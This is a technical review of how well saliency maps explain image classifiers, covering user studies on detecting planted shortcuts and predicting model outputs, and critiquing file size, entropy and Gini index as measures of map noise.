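Some evidence suggests that a saliency map can look right even when it comes from the wrong model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared gradient maps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other only on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had an average SSIM of 0.70, although their rank correlation was about 0.001. Some saliency methods also behave somewhat like edge detectors, which would outline the object whatever the model had learned.

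*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how people judge a model's predictions from explanations, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions, produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in the prediction. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

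In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the object. The paper's main result for this task is 40 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A person who could tell the answer in one case out of five and guessed in the rest would also average 40 percent.

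*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine-grained scales, because such ratings vary a lot from person to person. This weakens the 60 percent figure, which is based on ratings, more than the 40 percent figure, which is based on correct answers. The paper's other objections are mostly about how HIVE presents explanations that use training patches.

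The maps could have been faithful even though accuracy in the four-way task was low. If a network confuses two species of gull because their heads look alike, faithful maps for both species will mark the head, so they won't help a viewer choose between the two.

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to think aloud while they identified facial expressions from photographs, drawings and Grad-CAM maps. One participant, looking at a photograph masked by a map, said, "I should be correct since I see the curvy mouth highlighted by the AI". In a second study, ten people without clinical training judged skin lesions, and one found that the mask's uneven gray looked like variation in the lesion's color. Color variation is one of the standard warning signs of melanoma, so the way the map was rendered created false evidence about the patient.

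### Finding a planted flaw

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list in 2020 to test whether they could catch a bad model. More than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs with the predicted breeds and the maps, then rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

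One model was sound, and another had learned to rely on backgrounds. The researchers had given each of ten dog breeds its own background in that model's training set, with every beagle in front of a canyon and every pug on a highway. In the remaining conditions, the model had random weights in its last layer, had been trained on random labels, or had to classify breeds it had never seen.

Participants firmly rejected the models in the remaining conditions. They said they did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom because of the maps. The background model is a better test of the maps, because it can predict the right breed as long as the planted background is present. The table gives the mean ratings.

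| Maps shown | Sound model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the background model lower than the sound one, and most said the maps failed to highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the background model for sale, and as a group, they rejected it less decisively than the models with wrong breed names. With integrated gradients, people rated the background model slightly higher than the sound one.

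Every row covers the same two models, so the differences between rows come from the maps. The sound model's rating dropped by about a full point when its maps came from integrated gradients. A tester who rates a model by its maps is therefore partly rating the saliency method.

The study had no group that saw the predictions without maps, so it can't show how much of the drop in the top two rows was due to the maps. A pug on a highway in every picture might make people suspicious even without them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included a group without maps in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They also told some of their 200 participants, chosen at random, that the model might rely on a spurious signal, meaning a feature that occurs with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. About half of the participants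 had trained a model before.

Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested TCAV and influence functions. TCAV scores how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, which the tester has to name and illustrate with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. Participants again judged dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the median ratings.

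| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4, with or without the warning, as one would expect if its predictions looked fine. SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious, lowering the median to 3, a result reported as statistically significant for participants without the warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a tester who gives it has neither passed nor rejected the model. Only TCAV scores combined with a warning lowered the median to 2.

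TCAV has an advantage here that it would often lack in practice. It scores only concepts that someone has thought to test, so people who see a TCAV score for the shortcut already know what the shortcut is.

### Forecasting the model's answers

Whether people would recommend a model depends on how cautious they are as well as on what they understood about it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by testing whether people could predict a model's output. During training, 1,150 participants recruited online saw images with the model's predictions and, except in a baseline group, a map for each image. They then predicted the model's output for new images, shown without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a map can reveal the answer without teaching the viewer anything about the model.

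The measure of usefulness divides people's accuracy after training with maps by their accuracy after training without them:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is what a person predicts the model will answer after studying $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is what a person predicts after studying the same examples without maps. Predictions are scored by their agreement with the model, so a person has to predict its mistakes as well. Participants went through three sessions, and an overall score combines the results.

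One of the three tasks used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After training with Grad-CAM maps, participants correctly predicted its answers in 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent of cases in the three sessions. Without maps, the figures were 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy with maps was therefore 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34 times the accuracy without them, an average of 1.34.

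One of the other two tasks used a model that classified leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The other used a selection of ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. In each task, a control group saw maps computed from the image without using the model.

| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
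| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

(Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.)

The results for huskies and wolves are the best evidence for saliency maps in these studies. Every method beat the baseline, and the control shows that an arbitrary heatmap wasn't enough to produce these gains, so people had learned something about the model. The gains for leaves were smaller, and no method helped on ImageNet.

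The ranking of methods also differed between tasks. The ImageNet ranking is almost the reverse of the one for huskies and wolves, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the six methods. The ImageNet scores are close together and each condition had about 30 participants, so much of the ImageNet order could be chance. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that one method is the most useful for every task. Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method overall, but Grad-CAM has a slightly higher plain average across the three columns, at 1.11 to 1.09.

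Results probably differ between tasks because a map shows location and little else. In the husky and wolf task, the rule was about location, because the model used the background and ignored the animal. To understand why a model misclassified an ImageNet photograph, a viewer would often need to know whether the highlighted region's color, texture or shape mattered, which the map does not show.

### When looking does expose a shortcut

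The husky classifier comes from the best-known demonstration of an explanation exposing a shortcut. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained its predictions with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one image. The explanations highlighted the snow. Colin and colleagues recount that participants said whether they trusted the model before and after seeing the explanations, and that the explanations helped them detect the bias. But Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the classifier on biased photographs, so they already knew what the maps should show.

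In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tried to work out which shortcuts maps can reveal. They planted three in separate models: a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a slight blur of the background. Then they computed the SSIM between each map and a reference that marked only the planted feature. For X-rays of hands with the tag, the average was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the saliency method. With the blur it was only 0.13 to 0.21. The results for stripes resembled those for the tag. (An appendix table gives much higher values, 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same blur experiment, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

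Viewers can easily recognize a tag when a saliency map highlights it. Blur is harder to recognize because it has no outline, and a map that highlights a blurred background looks like one that highlights a background for any other reason. The snow behind a wolf is between the two in difficulty, since it covers a large area but viewers can name it.

The viewer also has to be looking at images that contain the tag. If the tag appears only on X-rays of one age group, a tester looking at other X-rays would have to notice something odd about ordinary maps from the shortcut model. On hand X-rays without the tag, guided backpropagation maps from the shortcut model and a sound model had an SSIM of 0.75, so there was little difference to notice. The SSIM was 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, but that larger difference needn't alert a tester either, because two sound models trained separately could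 also produce different maps.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise testers to compute maps for images that contain the suspected feature and for the class associated with it. Testers can do this only if they already suspect a particular feature.

A highlighted tag does not prove that a model relies on it, because maps from sound models, which did not use the tag, also marked it when it was present. On dog photographs with a tag, gradient maps from the sound model had an average SSIM of 0.76 with the tag-only reference, compared with 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag. A tester who took the highlighted tag as proof would have rejected both models. Comparing the maps with those of a model known to ignore the tag would help prevent this mistake, if one is available.

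The researchers used a more direct check to confirm that their planted shortcuts had worked. They pasted the tag into untagged images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if this happened in more than 85 percent of cases, and as sound if it happened in less than 10 percent for every class and every planted feature. Anyone who suspects a tag can run the same test. Maps are most useful earlier, when a tester looks through many of them and sees that they highlight a tag nobody had thought about. The available experiments provide little evidence of how often that happens, because participants saw small sets of images that someone else had chosen.

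### Whether the maps people like are the useful ones

People value explanations even when the explanations help them little. Participants in HIVE preferred a model with explanations and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percent more accurate. Yet in the same studies, participants struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones. If a developer asks colleagues which maps they prefer, their answers may have little to do with what the maps help them do.

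Automatic scores haven't proved a good substitute so far. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness scores they tested, such as those from removal tests, predicted whether a map would help people in their experiments. They also cite earlier work in which a map's overlap with regions marked by people did not correlate with how much it helped people make decisions. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a large user study on image tasks by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

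The faithfulness scores can still be right. A map can be perfectly faithful but too intricate for anyone to learn from, so it should score well on a removal test and people should do badly with it. A developer who wants maps for human readers therefore has to test them on human readers. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) is more optimistic. On a model with a planted shortcut, a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients scored better than the plain one on the paper's own faithfulness tests, and the paper calls that version the most promising for helping users find the problem. But a faithfulness score can't show whether users would find it more often.

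A map's readability seemed to matter in the experiments by Colin and colleagues. Two kinds of score were better than faithfulness scores at predicting where maps would fail to help: how complex the map was, and how hard it was to identify which feature in the highlighted area drove the decision. This makes a case for simple maps if the aim is to help a person understand something.

But a map can also be too simple to be informative. Zhang and colleagues showed 176 people pictures meant to convey a model's prediction of a facial expression, each for half a second or less, and asked them to choose among six expressions. Grad-CAM maps without the photograph had the smallest compressed files, smaller even than simple line drawings, and they conveyed the prediction worst. Longer viewing improved people's answers for every kind of picture except these maps. Grad-CAM's soft blobs had been the most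 useful maps for huskies and wolves, where people needed only to see that the model was using the background. They are much less useful for telling a prediction of disgust from one of anger, when both may depend on the mouth.

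## Compressed file size and other measures of noise

Zhang and colleagues compared their pictures by compressed file size, which is a noise measure, a number computed from a map alone to express how cluttered or irregular it is. Such measures are common. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and lists 51 under size, a category that includes file size, the number of highlighted pixels and the number of rules in a decision tree.

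Noise measures also take little computing time. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to run their removal test in two configurations on 5,040 images each. Saving 5,040 pictures and reading the file sizes takes minutes.

### Why irregular pictures make large files

A black picture with one white square has a short description: the size of the picture, and the position and width of the square. If every pixel has a random gray level unrelated to its neighbors, the shortest description is usually the full list of levels. Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact. For a picture $x$, it is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$:

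$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed programming language, $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$, and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. Choosing another language changes $K(x)$ by at most the length of a translator between the two. Most pictures have no short program, because there are far more pictures than short programs. Fewer than one picture in 500 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the raw data.

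No algorithm can compute $K(x)$ for every picture, but a compressed file provides an upper limit. The file and the program that unpacks it together print the picture, so $K(x)$ can't be more than their combined length. The unpacking program is the same for every picture, so only the file size varies.

A picture's compressed file size can be far larger than its Kolmogorov complexity. A few lines of code can generate a picture of pseudorandom noise, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, yet a PNG file of it is about as large as the raw data. A large file therefore shows only that the picture lacks the patterns that the file format can compress.

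Samek and colleagues argue, without mentioning Kolmogorov complexity, that a map should highlight only the relevant parts of the image, which makes it sparse and non-random, so good maps should compress better than noisy ones. This works if the relevant parts are few and compact. But they also point out that evidence for a class need not be in one place, and that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. A faithful map of such a scene could easily compress to a large file.

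### From scores to a file

To measure file size, a researcher first renders the map: pools the channels, deals with the sign and normalizes. Software then converts each score $E_i$ to one of 256 gray levels, which is what "8-bit" means, for example by

$$g_i = \text{round}\left(255 \cdot \frac{E_i - \min E}{\max E - \min E}\right)$$

It saves the result as a PNG or JPEG file, and the researcher averages the number of bytes over many images.

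The rounding step already removes detail, and how much it removes depends on the largest score. Suppose a map of 224 by 224 pixels consists of unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 2. The scores fill all 256 gray levels, so a PNG file needs nearly 8 bits per pixel, or about 50 KB. If one pixel is raised to 100, all the others fall between gray levels 0 and 5. The file then needs only about 2.6 bits per pixel and shrinks by two thirds, to about 16 KB, even though the other scores are as irregular as before. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile would bring the file back to about 50 KB.

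PNG is lossless, so the unpacked picture matches the saved one exactly. The encoder can replace each pixel by its difference from a prediction based on its neighbors to the left and above. A row with gray levels 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 becomes 10, 2, 2, 2, 2. The encoder then replaces repeated sequences with references to earlier copies and assigns shorter codes to more frequent values. Flat areas, steady ramps and repeated patterns therefore take few bytes, while independent noise still takes many because the differences are as random as the pixels.

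JPEG is a lossy format that divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform gray to the finest checkerboard. The encoder divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. Many of the fine patterns round to zero, and long runs of zeros take almost no space. A lower quality setting uses larger steps, which produce more zeros. JPEG files are therefore small for smooth pictures and for pictures whose irregularities are faint enough to disappear in the rounding.

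### Three methods compared by file size

Samek and colleagues compared plain gradients (which they call sensitivity maps), DeconvNet and LRP on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. ILSVRC2012 contains ImageNet photographs, mostly of objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes. They used one classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both scene datasets. The table gives the average file sizes in KB, with JPEGs saved at quality 90.

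| Dataset and format | Gradient | DeconvNet | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC2012, PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| SUN397, PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| MIT Places, PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| ILSVRC2012, JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| SUN397, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP has the smallest files in every row and the gradient the largest. The LRP file was the smallest for almost every image, so a few extreme pictures don't explain the result. The methods ranked in the same order on the removal test, with LRP first, DeconvNet second and the gradient last. Samek and colleagues treat the removal test as the main evidence and call complexity an auxiliary criterion.

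How much smaller the LRP files are than the gradient files depends heavily on the format. On ILSVRC2012, they are 13 percent smaller in PNG but 41 percent smaller in JPEG. This may be because LRP maps contain faint irregularities, which PNG stores exactly and JPEG rounds away.

The absolute file sizes mean little outside this experiment, because they depend on how the pictures were saved. A 9 by 9 pixel square covered 0.157 percent of an image, so the images were 227 by 227 pixels, or 155 KB of uncompressed color data. The gradient's PNG files were larger than that. Since PNG adds very little even to data it can't compress, the saved pictures must have had more pixels than the network's input or included extra data, such as transparency.

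The agreement between file size and the removal test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would match the removal test's ranking by chance one time in six. Repeating the comparison on three datasets adds less evidence than three independent trials would, because the methods were the same each time and two of the datasets shared a classifier.

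Adding random maps as a fourth entry might have broken the agreement between file size and the removal test. On SUN397, the gradient did worse in the removal test than destroying regions in random order. Samek and colleagues don't give a file size for random maps, but random scores are about as hard to compress as an image can be, so random maps would probably have had the largest files on this dataset without having the worst removal result.

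File size and the removal test don't agree much across datasets for LRP either. LRP's maps did better on the removal test for ILSVRC2012 than for the two scene datasets, but their average PNG size was practically the same for all three. The different classifier used for ILSVRC2012 could account for part of this.

Samek and colleagues pooled the color channels with a norm for the gradient and DeconvNet, but with a sum for LRP. Irregularities that differ between channels can therefore cancel in LRP maps but not in the others. But LRP maps also keep their signs and can alternate between positive and negative, which makes files larger. The difference in pooling could have shifted the comparison either way, and comparing the file sizes of every map under both rules would show by how much.

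All five of the paper's authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP, which had six authors. They argue that the removal test doesn't favor their method by construction, because it doesn't use the rule that scores must add up to the output. This is fair, and it holds for file size too, but it doesn't settle the question of pooling, which was chosen separately for each method.

### Entropy and the Gini index

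Samek and colleagues also measured entropy, and LRP maps again came out as the least complex. They used the entropy of the histogram of gray levels. If $q_g$ is the fraction of pixels with gray level $g$, then

$$H_{\text{hist}} = -\sum_{g=0}^{255} q_g \log_2 q_g$$

The value is 0 bits if all pixels have the same gray level and 8 bits if all 256 levels are equally common.

A different quantity also goes by the name of entropy. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, credit it to Bhatt and colleagues (2020). Here each pixel's share of the map's total takes the place of the fraction of pixels with a given gray level:

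$$p_i = \frac{|E_i|}{\sum_j |E_j|}, \qquad H_{\text{score}} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The value is 0 if one pixel holds the whole total and $\ln n$ if all $n$ pixels have equal shares. Subhash and colleagues say this definition is convenient to compute but doubt that it always matches what people consider complex.

The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, also describes how unevenly the total is distributed. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$,

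$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k - n - 1)\,a_k}{n \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k}$$

The Gini index is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if one pixel has nearly all of the total score. It is therefore high for sparse maps, unlike entropy, which is high for complex ones.

The two entropies can give opposite results. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels with the same positive score everywhere, the histogram entropy is 0 bits, the lowest possible, and the entropy of the shares is 10.8 nats, the highest possible. If a study reports "entropy" without a formula, readers can't tell which of the two was used.

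Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the Gini index or the entropy of the shares, but min-max scaling changes both. When it turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0), the Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.42. The map now counts as sparser, although the model and the ranking of the pixels haven't changed.

Some complexity measures also use the model. Subhash and colleagues describe one called effective complexity, which Nguyen and Martínez (2020) proposed. It is the smallest number of top-ranked pixels needed to keep the model's output within a set tolerance. This is closer to a removal test than to a noise measure, because two identical maps can get different values if they belong to different models.

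### Equal entropy, different pictures

In each of these maps of 4 by 4 pixels, eight pixels have a score of 1 and eight have a score of 0:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps have eight zeros and eight ones, so each has a histogram entropy of 1 bit. Their Gini indices are also equal, because their sorted scores are identical. In the numerator, the zeros add nothing and the ones add 1 + 3 + … + 15 = 64. Dividing by 16 × 8 gives a Gini index of 0.5.

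A run-length code gives different results. It stores each row separately as a list of runs, such as "two ones, two zeros". The left-half map takes 2 runs per row, or 8 in total, and the checkerboard takes 4 per row, or 16 in total.

| Measure | Left half | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the shares | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Gini index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of runs | 8 | 16 |
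| Sum of differences between neighbors | 4 | 24 |
| Smallest box around the bright pixels | 8 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Average histogram entropy in 2 by 2 blocks | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Entropy and the Gini index measure how a map distributes its total over pixels, but not where those pixels are, so they can't be used to judge whether a map looks noisy. There are 12,870 ways to place eight bright pixels in a 4 by 4 grid, and all of them have the same entropy and the same Gini index. Shuffling the pixels of a map that shows a clear bright dog makes it look like static, but the histogram, the shares and the sorted scores are unchanged, so both measures stay the same.

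File size depends on how the pixels are arranged. A 224 by 224 map with a white left half and a black right half takes a few hundred bytes as a PNG file. If the same pixels are scattered at random, any lossless format needs about 6.3 KB on average, or one bit per pixel.

A very short program can print the checkerboard, so the pattern is not a good example of noise. Run-length coding shortens only runs of identical pixels, so it gives the checkerboard the worst possible value. PNG can also replace a repeated pattern with a reference to an earlier copy, so it would store a large checkerboard in a small file.

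Dembinsky and colleagues describe two other measures that depend on how the scores are arranged. One is the area of the smallest box around the highlighted pixels. It requires a threshold for what counts as highlighted, and a single stray pixel in a corner can make the box several times larger. The other is the sum of differences between neighboring scores. It avoids the threshold but treats sharp and soft edges alike, because a jump from 0 to 1 adds as much as a gradual rise.

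### Maps that file size ranks wrongly

A blank map compresses to the smallest file but contains no information about the model. A method that always returned one white dot in the center would score almost as well. The Gini index gives the worst possible value to a blank map with equal positive scores, but it still gives nearly the best value to the single dot. Dembinsky and colleagues make a similar point with an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which is as simple and consistent as possible but very unlikely to be correct.

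Coarse maps produce small files for much the same reason as blank maps, which are easy to spot. The 49 numbers of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map determine the gray levels of all 50,176 pixels in the enlarged picture. Enlarging the map by copying scores produces blocks of uniform gray, while interpolation produces smooth ramps that JPEG can encode with only a few wave patterns. Both compress well, so 49 random numbers would produce a file about as small as a real Grad-CAM map's, and much smaller than that of a perfectly faithful map with a separate score for every pixel. To compare the two kinds of map fairly, one could average the pixel-level map over the same 7 by 7 grid before saving it.

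Blurring has a similar effect. If independent noise has a standard deviation of 20 gray levels, averaging over windows of 5 by 5 pixels reduces it to 4, most of which JPEG then rounds away. Blurring only processes the finished map, so it can't add information about the model. It can destroy some, because a single pixel with a score of 1 becomes a patch of 25 pixels with 0.04 each. Repeated blurring can keep improving the noise score until the map is nearly flat. SmoothGrad's maps can look similar to blurred ones, but SmoothGrad runs the model on noisy copies of the image and so collects new information.

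A sharp map can also be faithful. Suppose a classifier tells two species of tree apart by the jagged edge of the leaf. A faithful map would be a thin, jagged line. For a roughly round leaf 160 pixels across, the outline passes through at least 80 of the 784 JPEG blocks in a 224 by 224 picture, and JPEG needs many fine wave patterns to encode each of those blocks. A soft blob over the whole leaf would describe the model less accurately but make a smaller JPEG file. The blob might well make the larger PNG file, because its gray level changes almost everywhere, while the outline leaves most of the picture flat.

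The same map can have different file sizes depending on how a researcher saves it. Enlarging a map from 224 by 224 to 448 by 448 pixels by copying each pixel quadruples the number of pixels but adds no information, so the PNG file grows only a little. By contrast, a noisy map with 448 by 448 independent scores needs four times as much space as one with 224 by 224. Dividing file size by the number of pixels doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged map would then appear about four times simpler than the original.

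The JPEG quality setting determines how much noise adds to the file size. The encoder rounds the strength of each brightness pattern to a multiple of a step size. In the standard tables, the step size for the finest pattern is 20 at quality 90 and 99 at quality 50. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 gray levels, the strength it gives this pattern has the same standard deviation. At quality 90, the encoder rounds strengths below 10 to zero, which removes the pattern from about 95 percent of blocks. At quality 50, the strength would have to exceed 49.5 to be kept, which practically never happens. Two maps that differ only in faint, fine noise can therefore have clearly different file sizes at one setting and almost equal ones at another.

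A large file may also be due to the model rather than the saliency method. Samek and colleagues note that a random classifier produces random maps. File sizes are therefore comparable only between maps of the same model and images, saved with the same rendering, resolution, format and quality.

### How recent studies use noise measures

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang and colleagues used file size to estimate how much effort it takes to view a picture, which is easier to defend than using it to judge faithfulness. They were comparing photographs, line drawings and Grad-CAM maps, and found no reliable measure for such a mixture. Ordinary JPEG handles hard edges poorly, which would have biased the comparison against the drawings. They therefore used JPEG XL, a newer format with a lossless mode that predicts each pixel from its neighbors and stores only the errors. They also saved the pictures in its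 lossy mode, at quality 99, to account for how people perceive coarse and fine patterns.

Besides file size, they measured local entropy by dividing each picture of 256 by 256 pixels into blocks of 11 by 11, computing the histogram entropy of each block and averaging the results. Photographs were more complex than drawings on both measures. The two measures gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM, whose maps had small files but higher local entropy than the line drawings.

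This can happen because local entropy, like ordinary entropy, depends on how many pixels have each gray level and not on how the pixels are arranged within the block. In a block that shows the slope of a soft blob, each of the 11 columns may have its own gray level, which gives an entropy of 3.46 bits. A block with a black line one pixel wide on white has an entropy of only 0.44 bits. But the slope takes up little space in the file because each of its pixels is easy to predict from its neighbors. The paper's user study found that the blobs were not easy to read, and neither result shows otherwise.

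Other studies use complexity as one of several criteria for choosing a method. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained two networks to identify the decade of a global temperature map. They scored saliency methods on five properties, including complexity and faithfulness, using two measures for each. They report each result as an improvement over a map of uniform random scores. This baseline is useful because a Gini index of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the index of a random map.

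Integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input did well on complexity and faithfulness but poorly on randomization tests. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad showed the opposite pattern. The complexity results also differed between the two networks, so they may not hold for a third.

The good complexity scores of gradient times input may be partly due to simple arithmetic. Bommer and colleagues standardized the temperatures at each location, so many input values lie near zero, and multiplying by them pushes many scores toward zero. If the gradient were pure noise, and the gradient and inputs were independent and normally distributed, the Gini index would be 0.41 for the gradient alone and 0.57 for the product. Both maps would beat the baseline of uniform random scores, which have a Gini index of 0.33, without containing any information about what the network had learned.

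## Whether a cleaner map is a more faithful one

A low noise score counts in a map's favor only if noise is an error. *SmoothGrad* raised the possibility that the scattered bright pixels in a gradient map are pixels the network uses. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, reject this explanation after two experiments. But noise has several causes, and whether it is an error may depend on the cause.

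### Where the noise comes from

A network's output can rise steadily while its gradient changes sharply. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the straight line $x$, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Moving $x$ by 0.003, less than one step on a scale of 256 gray levels, can take the derivative from its highest value almost to its lowest. Networks with ReLU units and max pooling consist of many linear pieces, and their gradients jump where two pieces meet. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) adds that standard training does not regularize gradients with respect to the input, so nothing keeps these jumps small.

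Here, a derivative of −9 correctly predicts what happens if $x$ changes by a millionth. But if $x$ rises by 0.1, the output also rises by about 0.1. A reader who takes the gradient as the effect of a visible change gets both the size and the direction wrong.

To find the source of the noise in saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They found that many background features stayed active in every convolutional layer. ReLU blocks only negative inputs, so these activations pass through, and backpropagation sends derivatives back along the same route to the background pixels. Each layer multiplies the derivatives, so small, irrelevant ones near the output can grow large by the time they reach the image.

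Kim and colleagues tested whether the background mattered by switching off the background activations of 100 correctly classified images in random order. They tracked the correct class's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any other class. The average lead stayed positive throughout, and they conclude that background activations are mostly irrelevant. But a gradient map explains the score, which can fall a long way without the class losing its lead. If the score drops from 12 to 7 while the runner-up stays at 5, the prediction doesn't change, even though the background accounted for 5 of the 12 points.

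In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues pasted the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels into the corner of every training image and trained a new network. Test accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.6 to 73.1 percent, but the gradient on the patch was not zero. Because the patch is the same in every image, it can't help tell the classes apart, so they treat its gradient as noise.

That gradient may still describe the model correctly. Suppose a linear model learned $f(x) = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ from images in which $x_2$ was always 1. The second pixel added 5 to every output, so it was useless for distinguishing the images. But raising it to 2 would raise the output by 5, as the gradient indicates. The patch experiment is good evidence that networks are sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the label, but it isn't evidence that the map shows a sensitivity the network doesn't have.

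Downsampling, which shrinks the feature maps between layers, leaves regular patterns in the gradients. Suppose a layer moves a three-pixel-wide window along a row two pixels at a time. Every other pixel falls into two windows and the rest into one, so with equal weights the gradients alternate between 2 and 1. Max pooling keeps the largest of, say, four neighboring values, so that value gets the whole derivative and the other three get zero. If the two largest values are 0.50 and 0.49, raising the smaller one by 0.02 moves the derivative to a different pixel. The resulting stripes and holes correctly describe how the output responds to tiny changes, even though they look like software faults.

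Finally, two networks with the same design and training data can produce different maps because training started from different random weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard network, on ten ImageNet classes. All of them reached a validation accuracy between 87.4 and 89.1 percent. For each image, the researchers computed the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the networks, then compared the overall size of the two:

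$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59 for plain gradients, so the variation between networks was 1.7 times as large as the pattern they shared. Gradient maps of the same image from two such networks would have a cosine similarity of roughly $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$, or 0.26, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Fixing the starting weights helped only somewhat, because the random order of the training images also caused variation.

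Integrated gradients had a ratio of 0.70, and adding SmoothGrad gave 0.68, so averaging over noisy images did not reduce this kind of variation. Grad-CAM at the top layer reached 2.36, the best value for this network. However, Grad-CAM maps normally contain no negative scores, which alone raises the ratio. Random maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73 even though they share no pattern.

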